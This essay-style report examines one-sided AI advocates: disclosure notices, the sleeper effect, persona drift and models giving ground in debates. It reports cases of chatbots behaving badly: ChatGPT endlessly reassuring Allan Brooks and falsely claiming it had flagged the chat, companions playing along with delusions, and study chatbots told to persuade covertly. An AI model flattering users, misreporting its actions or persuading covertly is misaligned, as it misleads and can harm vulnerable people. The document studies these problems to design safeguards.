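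The message should also give the visitor a specific claim that she can look up or take to a doctor, such as "Studies that use genetic differences have not found a clear protective effect," rather than just "Some experts disagree." It should come from a critic that is free to agree with parts of the case, because a second advocate told to disagree with everything could leave her choosing between two exaggerations.

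The debate student needs this less during a round, because she is supplying the opposing case herself. It would help her more afterwards, when the app could list the evidence its advocate left out and correct any mistakes the advocate made.

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43 percent of groups before the debate and 63 percent after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65 percent. But when some of the participants went on to discuss the question in a chat room, their accuracy barely changed, from 63 percent before the discussion to 62 percent after it. So the workplace team might do well to hear both sides and vote privately before discussing the question. However, the researchers formed the voting groups afterward, so participants didn't know their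 votes would be combined.

Even after seeing both sides, people were wrong in 30 percent of their final judgments about COVID-19 and 42 percent of those about unfamiliar technology. Carro and colleagues also asked five widely used commercial models the technology questions, without assigning them a side or showing them a debate. The models answered between 85 and 93 percent correctly.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers picked well-documented facts that were probably in the models' training data. Debate is meant for harder questions, where nobody can simply trust the model's answer. But many questions people ask a one-sided assistant are easier. If the visitor with high blood pressure asks whether alcohol can raise it, she would probably do better if the assistant dropped its assigned side and told her what the evidence shows than if a second assistant argued the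 opposite side.

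## What remains after the source is forgotten

A visitor may leave the wine producers' website knowing that its assistant argues one side, and three weeks later remember only that some study linked wine to a healthier heart. The experiments on disclosure and on single advisers can't show whether this happens, because they measured people's beliefs soon after they heard the arguments. Psychologists who asked again days or weeks later have found that a reason for distrusting a message can stop affecting people's beliefs while the message keeps some of its influence.

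### The sleeper effect

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and asked for their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The film had changed opinions more among the soldiers asked after nine weeks. The researchers called this the sleeper effect. One of their explanations was that the soldiers distrusted the film's source at first, then forgot the source sooner than the content.

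Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this idea with messages on subjects such as antihistamines and atomic submarines, attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. Over time, the messages from trusted sources lost influence, while those from distrusted sources kept theirs or gained slightly. But most participants could still name the source when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore revised the explanation, proposing that people still remember the source, but its link to the message weakens, so they can think of the message without thinking of who said it.

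If this is right, a user might answer correctly, when asked, that the wine assistant was an advocate, yet not think of it when a friend offers her a glass. A well-timed reminder should then help. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tried this in 1953 by reminding some participants of a distrusted source just before asking for their opinions again. Agreement with the message fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who got the reminder and rose by 0.11 among those who didn't, though neither change was statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

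Later researchers had trouble reproducing the delayed rise. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments to find out when it occurs. In the last one, people read an argument against a four-day working week and a note discrediting the argument. Six weeks later, the full-length argument had gained influence only among people who saw the note after the argument rather than before it. Pratkanis and colleagues suggest that the argument and the note act like two opposing messages, and that the sleeper effect appears when the note's influence fades faster than the argument's.

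*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of results. The first follow-up took place after an average of 18 days.

| What people received | Average change in agreement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message alone | −0.11 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

On average, the rise in agreement with distrusted messages was no bigger than the change among people who had received no message. But when the warning came after the message, and people had the ability or motivation to think about what they had read, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group past about a tenth of its members. When the warning came first, agreement hardly changed over time.

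Eleven of the data sets recorded how many people remembered the warning at the follow-up, and the sleeper effect was larger where fewer people remembered it. In ten of the eleven, fewer than one participant in ten did. But researchers mostly asked open questions, so some people who couldn't name the warning might have recognised it if shown it.

### A notice at the start of a chat

A notice at the start of a chat comes before the arguments, so these results give little reason to expect the arguments' effect to grow or disappear later. Kumkale and Albarracín found that people who were warned first were still somewhat persuaded, and stayed that way. If Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants behaved similarly, the 6.3-point shift among people who saw the full notice would last.

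But forgetting a warning can only restore persuasion that the warning had reduced, and many of the older warnings reduced it little. When the warning came after the message and people were able and motivated to think, they initially agreed with the message only 0.11 standard deviations more than people who hadn't received the message. In the other conditions, including all those where the warning came first, the difference was 0.29. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice came first but reduced the shift by about half, so more persuasion could return once people forgot it.

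Two of the older experiments found large delayed rises in persuasion after an early warning. In both, the researchers made sure people paid close attention to the message and its source. Kumkale and Albarracín excluded one of the two results as an outlier, but together they are a reason not to assume that a prominent notice will keep working just because it came first.

A chat also differs from a typical experiment of this kind, in which people read a page or two that didn't affect them much. A user can argue back, and may exchange twenty messages after a single notice. Most of the older warnings also questioned the source's credibility or described the message as false, and a notice about an assigned side does neither of these things.

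Telling people that an assistant argues only one side looks riskier if they hear it after reading the arguments. The colleague who joined the team in March may read the devil's advocate's objections for weeks before learning that someone told it to object. Her job gives her reason to think about the objections, and the warning comes last. The sleeper effect was strongest under these conditions, and an operator who saves the explanation for the end of the conversation creates them too.

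*The continued influence effect and situation models* gives a possible reason why timing matters. People who know from the start how credible a source is can build that into their understanding of the information. People who learn it later may store it as a separate memory that stays linked to the information only for a while. Labels on fake news, which readers may notice only after the headline, seem to have a similar weakness. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* reports that the labels help briefly but that partisan bias returns with time.

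Operators could repeat the notice. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested a comparable idea with a short text that prepared people for misleading claims about climate science. Some participants read the text again about ten days later, and the researchers tested resistance up to 30 days after the first reading. Such boosters increased long-term resistance. A one-sided assistant could show its notice whenever a user returns, and add a line to any reply the user copies or saves, since she may still have the text after she has forgotten the chat.

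### Remembering which source said what

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is knowing that you have come across something before, from source memory, which is knowing where. People often work out the source from other details they remember, such as what the page looked like or how hard they had to think, rather than recalling it directly. When two sources leave similar memories, people mix them up.

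In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested source memory for work done with a chatbot. They had 184 people think of ideas for solving problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants did each step either alone or with the chatbot. A week later, they saw 40 of their own items mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said which ones they had worked on and whether they had used AI for each step.

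People remembered the source of an idea best when they had done everything themselves. If the idea came from working with the chatbot and they wrote the sentence alone, the odds of remembering its source correctly were 95 percent lower. If they had the idea alone and wrote the sentence with the chatbot, the odds were 86 percent lower. Odds are different from chances, so someone who would otherwise be right 19 times out of 20 would still be right about half the time if their odds fell by 95 percent. Participants also overestimated the accuracy of their memories by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

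This is a problem for the workplace team, because its advice to staff will mix sentences from several people with points the devil's advocate raised. A month later, a team member might remember the claim that light drinking protects the heart and think a colleague had found it in a review of the evidence. However, Zindulka and colleagues only asked whether people remembered using AI, and someone could remember that correctly but forget that the AI had been arguing a side.

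That second mistake should be easier to make if the advocate looks like an ordinary assistant. A student who practises debating in the same chat window where she asks health questions will later have few details to help her tell the two sources apart. Giving the advocate its own name, colours and writing style might help, although neither Zindulka and colleagues nor the sleeper-effect researchers tested this.

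Forgetting doesn't turn the earlier conversation into a deception, because the student knew then that the assistant was arguing one side, so its claims were performative. But once she has forgotten this, she may rely on those claims as much as a visitor who never saw a notice. If an operator could easily prevent this and doesn't, Shiffrin's charge of negligence seems to apply.

### Facts learned from fiction

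Fiction is another case in which readers know the writer isn't asserting what the text says, yet they can still learn false facts from it. In a 2003 study by Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger, people read short stories in which some passing remarks about the real world were wrong, as when a character names the wrong capital for a country. On a later test of general knowledge, they gave the stories' wrong answers more often than people who hadn't read those errors. Many of the story readers also thought they had known those answers before the experiment.

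In 2006, Marsh and Lisa Fazio tried to prevent this. Warning readers in advance that the stories might contain errors didn't make them rely on the stories any less. Having readers press a key each time they noticed an error did, but readers still gave some of the false answers. A general notice before a debate round may be similarly weak against particular false claims, and a prompt beside each claim might work better.

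In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 people read either a story containing false claims about the real world or an unrelated one. The false claims had a larger effect on readers tested two weeks later than on those tested straight away. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs immediately after reading, but certainty was back to normal among those tested after two weeks. The study was small, but it found this sleeper effect in readers who knew from the start that the text was fiction.

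Readers know that a thriller's plot is invented, but they can reasonably learn facts about Venice from one set there, because writers usually get the background right. Likewise, a debate student expects an assistant arguing an assigned side to cite real studies. If the assistant invents a trial of nurses, she may still believe in the trial long after she has forgotten which side it supported. This is another reason for operators to forbid invented evidence, even when users fully understand the exercise.

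### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the largest study to follow chatbot users over time, though it had a different purpose. It tested whether a company could quietly change its users' politics. The researchers built a chatbot for everyday tasks, gave participants four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

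| Group | What the chatbot did | What users were told |
|---|---|---|
| Covert (1,422 people) | Argued briefly against the user's view for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally | Nothing about the instruction |
| One overt conversation (632) | Behaved normally for eight weeks; a separate chatbot in the final survey then argued against the user's view | No notice of an assigned side, but the chatbot argued openly |
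| Control (1,106) | Behaved normally; the final survey included a chat about autumn | Nothing about an assigned side, since there was none |

Everyone had agreed to take part in a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but they weren't told who might be persuading them or of what.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.000 to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). Velez and colleagues estimate that, on a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect would change about 1 percent of votes and the overt effect about 21 percent.

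The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. Basic income came up in about 3.4 percent of its conversations, and four users in ten never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added a news story and conversation starters to encourage economic topics. When it did come up, the sentences that named it typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Adjusting for users who never heard the chatbot argue its side raises the estimated effect only to 0.068, so the brevity of the arguments probably mattered too.

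None of this tests whether people forget a frame. The covert group had no frame to forget, because nobody told its members that the chatbot was arguing an assigned side. People in the overt group could tell that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, but they gave their opinions right after the conversation. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the far larger overt effect would have lasted.

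The small covert effect is also a poor guide to the wine producers' website. Visitors go there to ask about wine, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

An earlier test on the same platform provides some evidence about duration. In July 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly assigned 4,423 people to one of two versions of a chatbot and paid them to discuss social media and mental health with it. One version argued that social media is beneficial and was instructed never to present this as "one side" or reveal its lean. The other gave a balanced account.

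The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Sleeper-effect research would predict this kind of decline for a message people had no reason to distrust.

One of the five survey questions, whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health, was close to a factual one. The slanted chatbot lowered agreement by 0.19 standard deviations at first, and agreement was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. So one week of selective evidence may affect people's beliefs about the research for a couple of months. Velez and colleagues hadn't registered this test in advance, and the other four questions showed less lasting change, so the result needs repeating.

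### Testing for a forgotten notice

To find out whether a frame lasts, researchers would have to tell people which side an assistant is arguing, wait, and then measure both what they believe and what they remember about the assistant. None of the studies described here did all of that with a chatbot, but their methods could be combined.

Researchers could add a delay to the test suggested for the disclosure experiments, in which an assistant argues for every claim in a set although only half are true. They would limit the assistant to real evidence and randomly assign each person to one of five groups:

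- no notice;
- a notice before the conversation;
- the same notice after it;
- a notice before, plus a reminder just before the final questions;
- no conversation.

Half of each group would rate the claims again immediately, and the other half a month later. Using different people each time matters because someone who had rated the claims again immediately might repeat that rating a month later.

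In the delayed session, researchers should ask about beliefs before the notice, since a question about the notice would act as a reminder. They could then ask increasingly specific questions, starting with where the participant came across a claim, then whether the assistant was neutral, and finally which side it argued. If everyone had also used a neutral assistant in the first session, the answers would show how often people attribute the advocate's claims to the neutral assistant. Including a few claims that neither assistant had mentioned would identify participants who were guessing.

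The results would need careful reading, because a notice can stop making a difference in two ways. Suppose people without a notice move 12 points towards the advocate's claims at first, and people with one move 6. These are some possible results a month later:

| Total shift after a month, no notice | Total shift after a month, notice before | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 6 points | The notice still works |
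| 12 points | 10 points | People stopped discounting the arguments |
| 5 points | 5 points | The arguments faded, and the notice no longer matters |

The second result would be a sleeper effect and the most worrying for operators. The memory questions and the reminder group would help explain it. If people recognise the notice when asked, and those who got a reminder stay at 6 points, then people still remember the notice but don't think of it unprompted, so timely reminders should work. If most people no longer recognise the notice, operators would do better to attach the warning to the claims themselves, wherever users save or share them.

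Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most of the older ones, which typically had 27 people in the group that received a warning. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, researchers need about 250 people in each group. For a difference of 0.1, they need nearly 1,600. Keeping that many people for a month is feasible, since 81 percent of Velez and colleagues' participants answered the final survey after eight weeks.

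## How the frame breaks down in long conversations

A student doesn't need a month to lose track of which side an assistant was arguing. An hour of debate practice may be enough, and the assistant can lose track too. The frame can fail in four ways:

1. The user stops treating the conversation as an exercise.
2. The user asks a sincere question and the assistant answers in its role.
3. The assistant drops or softens its assigned side.
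4. Someone reads an excerpt without knowing about the set-up.

Researchers have measured the assistant's lapses much more thoroughly than the other lapses. The evidence about users comes mostly from transcripts and press reports of people who came to serious harm, many of whom had never agreed to an exercise.

### Models that drift from their role

Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned role during a conversation. In 2024, Li and colleagues had Meta's LLaMA-2-70B chat with itself and found significant drift within eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suggested that the model gives the system prompt less weight as a conversation gets longer because the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text the model is responding to.

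*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that as conversations went on, models playing a persona answered a personality questionnaire less like the persona and more like the same model with no persona. They also handled unsafe requests more as they would have without the persona. If one-sided assistants behave the same way, an advocate for moderate drinking would slowly turn back into an ordinary assistant, while users still saw a notice that it was arguing one side.

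Some conversations draw a model away from its usual assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested this with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of several domains, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in philosophical conversations about AI and therapy-like conversations about emotional problems. A debate about wine could become therapy-like if the student starts to talk about a parent's drinking.

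Newer models drift too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary, which many products do to save space, didn't reliably undo the drift. Adding an "anchor" prompt brought all 23 models closer to their usual manner.

These studies tested personalities and manners, not sides in a factual dispute. One result suggests that a role could be harder to maintain in a debate than in other conversations. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Baltaji and colleagues found in 2024 that telling groups of models to debate made their personas less stable.

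### A debate partner that gives ground

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) tested a setup much closer to the debate-practice app. The researchers gave 266 Americans each a controversial topic, such as whether high schools should require community service. Some participants debated it for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to oppose the participant's view. Others only read a statement of the opposing view. Afterwards, the researchers asked both the participants and the model how much they agreed with the motion.

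| Average change on a five-point scale, in either direction | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Person read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Person debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Person debated a chatbot that knew their background and views | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the chatbot didn't change their opinions significantly more than people who read a statement. The model usually moved towards the middle without switching sides. In the 84 conversations with the standard chatbot, the average gap between the person's position and the model's fell from 3.46 points to 1.71. The model did most of the moving in 44 of these conversations, and the person did in 22. Participants noticed the gap closing but underestimated by how much.

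The final question could have led GPT-4o to step out of its role, so these figures may exaggerate how much it softened during the debate. But a separate analysis of the messages also found that it changed its stance, though less often as the conversations went on. The risk of softening may therefore depend more on how hard the user pushes at the start than on how long the conversation lasts.

A student who wins a point against an AI advocate like GPT-4o learns little about how good her argument was. GPT-4o changed its stance after about 41 percent of messages that used logical argument, 40 percent of those that appealed to emotion and 40 percent of those that told a personal story. The student could easily read too much into a concession, because when an advocate gives up a position it was told to defend, a listener has some reason to think that the argument against it was strong.

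Jiang and colleagues left out purely factual topics, and GPT-4o is an old model. A model might be better at keeping to its side when it has studies to cite, or it might give in faster when the student cites better ones. Giving in would defeat the purpose of debate practice, but a visitor to the wine producers' website might be better off if the assistant drifted towards balance, although she would have no way to tell when it had.

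### Asking for a straight answer after the debate

Suppose the student ends the round and asks the assistant what the evidence shows. The assistant may answer sincerely, in the sense that it is no longer arguing a side, and still give a different answer from the one it would have given before the debate.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to fulfil risky requests. Pairs of models then debated each question for ten rounds, with each model arguing one side, and afterwards answered it again. The researchers also tested whether the models made different choices when they had to act on their answers.

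| Model | Stated answers that changed | Average move away from first answer, on a 100-point scale | Choices that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 19.1 | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 17.8% |

GPT-5 doesn't seem to change its answers at random. In another part of the study, it changed only 1.7 percent of its answers to political questions after researching related topics on the web. But every model in a debate both argued a side and heard an opponent, so the experiment can't show which of these led to the changed answers. Hearing an opponent may be enough, since GPT-5 changed 72.7 percent of its answers when another model simply tried to persuade it with information.

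Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, and a model may be steadier on a factual question, such as whether alcohol can raise blood pressure. Still, an operator can't assume that the assistant will return to a neutral assessment when the round ends, because the whole debate is still in its context. It would be safer for the app to send the student's question to a new conversation without the arguments.

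### People who took a story as fact

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he spent 300 hours talking to it and came to believe he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The New York Times analysed the transcript of more than a million words, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's account.

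Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether this was real, and it reassured him every time. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who review five such cases, quote one of his questions: "You're not just hyping me up, right". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on the scene so far. She says that in a story about a world-changing discovery, telling the hero to get some sleep would have been "pretty lame".

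Nobody had set up an exercise, so Brooks had no frame to forget. His case is better evidence about sincere questions, because it shows that a chatbot can keep giving answers that fit the story to someone who plainly wants to know the truth. An operator who writes "answer honestly if the user asks" into a system prompt shouldn't assume that the model will recognise a sincere question.

Fine print at the bottom of every conversation served as a label, warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but ChatGPT insisted that everything was true. It also praised and agreed with Brooks far more often than he raised doubts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran automated classifiers on the transcript. According to Futurism, they flagged more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement."

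An excerpt was persuasive too. Brooks texted a screenshot to his best friend with a joke about becoming rich, and the friend replied, "You might be onto something!" The friend and others later came to share the delusion, but by then the friend had heard much more from Brooks, so the screenshot alone doesn't explain his belief.

Brooks finally stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. But when the New York Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude parts of the original conversation to continue, both carried on much as ChatGPT had. Gemini did better when it was given the whole story at once, from outside the conversation, than when it had to continue from the middle. This is another reason to answer a sincere question in a new conversation.

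When an assistant steps out of a role, its reply can be as false as one given within it. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports Adler's finding that ChatGPT, in its confession to Brooks, said it had flagged the conversation for OpenAI to review. ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

In other cases, fiction was more obviously part of the conversation. McGill University describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He thought he was a Sith assassin from Star Wars, and his companion on the chatbot app Replika played along. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose repeated sexual role-play developed into a ritual message for preserving the chatbot's personality. The chatbot then told the user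 that the message had created a kind of consciousness.

These cases show that people can come to believe a story they helped to write and that a chatbot can encourage them, but not how often this happens. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who had come forward because they felt harmed, many of them through a support group. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion. Nolan cites a count of at least 17 reported cases, which leaves out everyone who never told a journalist or a researcher. The companies have better data, but Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that they tend to publish what reflects well on them.

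The cases also don't show what caused the beliefs. Brooks used cannabis during those weeks, and a psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode, while his therapist didn't think he was psychotic. A debate student who has set up a one-hour round is in a very different position, and the more likely risk for her is leaving with a few wrong beliefs about wine.

Moore and colleagues also had trouble distinguishing role-play from sincere statements. They revised their instructions to an AI annotator many times to help it tell the two apart. A debating assistant has to make the same judgment about a single message while the user waits for a reply.

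### What a reminder tells the user

New York and California have passed laws requiring some chatbots to repeat a notice during long conversations. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires the operator of an "AI companion" to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

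California's SB 243 set the same interval for users the operator knows are minors (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). The notice had to remind them that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. For adults, the law required a notice only if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. In September 2026, California added more protections for minors, including time limits (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

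None of the three example products clearly falls under New York's reminder rule. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. The system must also remember earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A debating app needn't do any of this. The law also exempts systems that a business uses only internally, such as the workplace devil's advocate.

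The argument for reminders is about attachment. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the New York legislator Alex Bores says that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that an interruption can break this process. His reasoning is plausible, but it isn't evidence from a test. An interruption might also help however the notice is worded, by giving a tired person a chance to stop.

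The evidence against reminders that the chatbot isn't human is stronger for beliefs than for attachment. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, labeling the AI made no measurable difference to persuasion, even with a banner on the screen throughout. Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, so a reminder every three hours would have told him about 100 times that it wasn't human, which he already knew. All 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and someone can believe an AI is conscious while agreeing that it isn't human.

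Users can learn from these reminders, as from the EU's AI label, that they aren't talking to a human, but not that someone assigned the assistant a side. Repeating the reminder every three hours for a year doesn't change this.

A newer New York law comes a little closer. Among other things, it bans output "framed as the covered AI companion's personal opinions" (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). It covers almost any chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation with someone under 18, with exceptions for purposes such as customer service. The governor signed it on 28 October (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

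A debating app for schools would probably have to stop its assistant from saying "I believe that wine protects the heart." But "The research shows that wine protects the heart" isn't framed as an opinion, and it is more likely to mislead a student who has forgotten the exercise. (The same law bans promoting unlawful alcohol use to minors, so the app's operator might prefer a different motion.)

### Four repairs

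A persistent label can help a user who has lost track of the exercise, if it states which side the assistant is arguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's fuller notice worked in short chats, but the Brooks case is a reason not to rely on small print that the conversation contradicts. The app should display the label itself, because a model that stops keeping to its role could also stop giving the disclaimer.

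The app can periodically restate which side the assistant is arguing, to the model, the student or both. Repeating the instruction to the model, out of the student's sight, should help it stay in its role, judging by the anchor prompt in *ContextEcho*. Reminding the student may help until she gets used to the reminders. Fixed intervals seem a poor choice for these, because most practice sessions would end before a three-hour reminder appeared, and she would stop noticing one that appeared every five minutes. The app could instead remind her whenever she changes the subject.

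Stepping out of the role to answer a sincere question is the most important repair, because it is one of the conditions for advocacy that doesn't deceive. It is also the hardest to automate, because "Is that really true?" can be a challenge within the debate or a sincere question. If the assistant steps out unnecessarily, the student loses a few seconds, but if it wrongly stays in the role, she may act on a one-sided answer about somebody's health. The assistant should therefore step out when in doubt, and the app should also have a button for asking questions outside the debate.

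Closing with the other side's case supplies the evidence the assistant left out, but it doesn't help a student who shuts her laptop halfway through or a friend who sees only a screenshot. It also shouldn't replace the opening notice, because the sleeper effect is most likely when a warning comes after the arguments.

### An hour of debate practice

Suppose the student sets a one-hour round, takes the sceptical side, and asks the assistant to argue that moderate drinking protects the heart. A line above each of its replies reads "Arguing for the motion, as you asked."

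After fifteen minutes, she brings up the genetic studies and says they settle the matter. The assistant might soften and say something like "That's a great point, and the evidence for a benefit does look weak." She would then lose her opponent and might overrate her argument. A better reply would admit the fact but keep arguing the assistant's side: "Those studies haven't found a clear protective effect. But my side would say the observational studies looked at what people actually drank, and you still have to explain why moderate drinkers did better." If the app's designers want the assistant to concede lost points, it can say that its side is giving up the point for this round, so that she doesn't mistake the concession for the assistant's own assessment.

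Ten minutes later she writes that her father has high blood pressure and drinks two glasses of wine every evening, and that she wonders if he should cut down. She hasn't pressed the button or said she is leaving the debate. If the assistant stayed in role, it would mention real studies that link moderate drinking to healthier hearts. Her personal story might also make the assistant more agreeable but no more honest about its role.

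The assistant can repair this by stopping the round and telling the student, "I'm leaving the debate to answer this. I've only been giving you one side, so please don't rely on it for your father. Two or more drinks a day can raise blood pressure, and it's worth him asking his doctor about cutting down." The app should generate this answer in a new conversation that contains only her question and the facts about her father. Memory of earlier chats should be switched off because, as Toner points out, ChatGPT's memory feature can carry old conversations into an apparently fresh one. The assistant should resume the debate only when the student says she wants to.

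Suppose a student has been practicing a debate with the assistant for forty minutes. She stops arguing and writes that this is all useful and that she will put the first three studies in her biology essay. She no longer treats the conversation as an exercise, but she hasn't asked a question, so a rule that the assistant should drop its role when asked a sincere question wouldn't apply. The assistant has to notice that she is about to use the material outside the debate. It could say, "I picked those three because they help my side. For an essay you'll also need the genetic studies, and I can list what else I left out."

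When the round ends, the app briefly summarizes the other side's case and corrects any mistakes the assistant made. She copies the assistant's best paragraph into a group chat anyway, because it was well written. Her friends haven't seen the motion, the line above the replies or the closing summary, so the paragraph looks to them like a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question about wine.

The app can add a label to any text a user copies: "Written for debate practice. It argues one side on purpose and leaves out evidence against it." The user could delete the label, and a screenshot wouldn't include it unless it was already on screen. That is a reason to put the label inside each reply as well as at the top of the page, since a screenshot of one paragraph would cut off the top.
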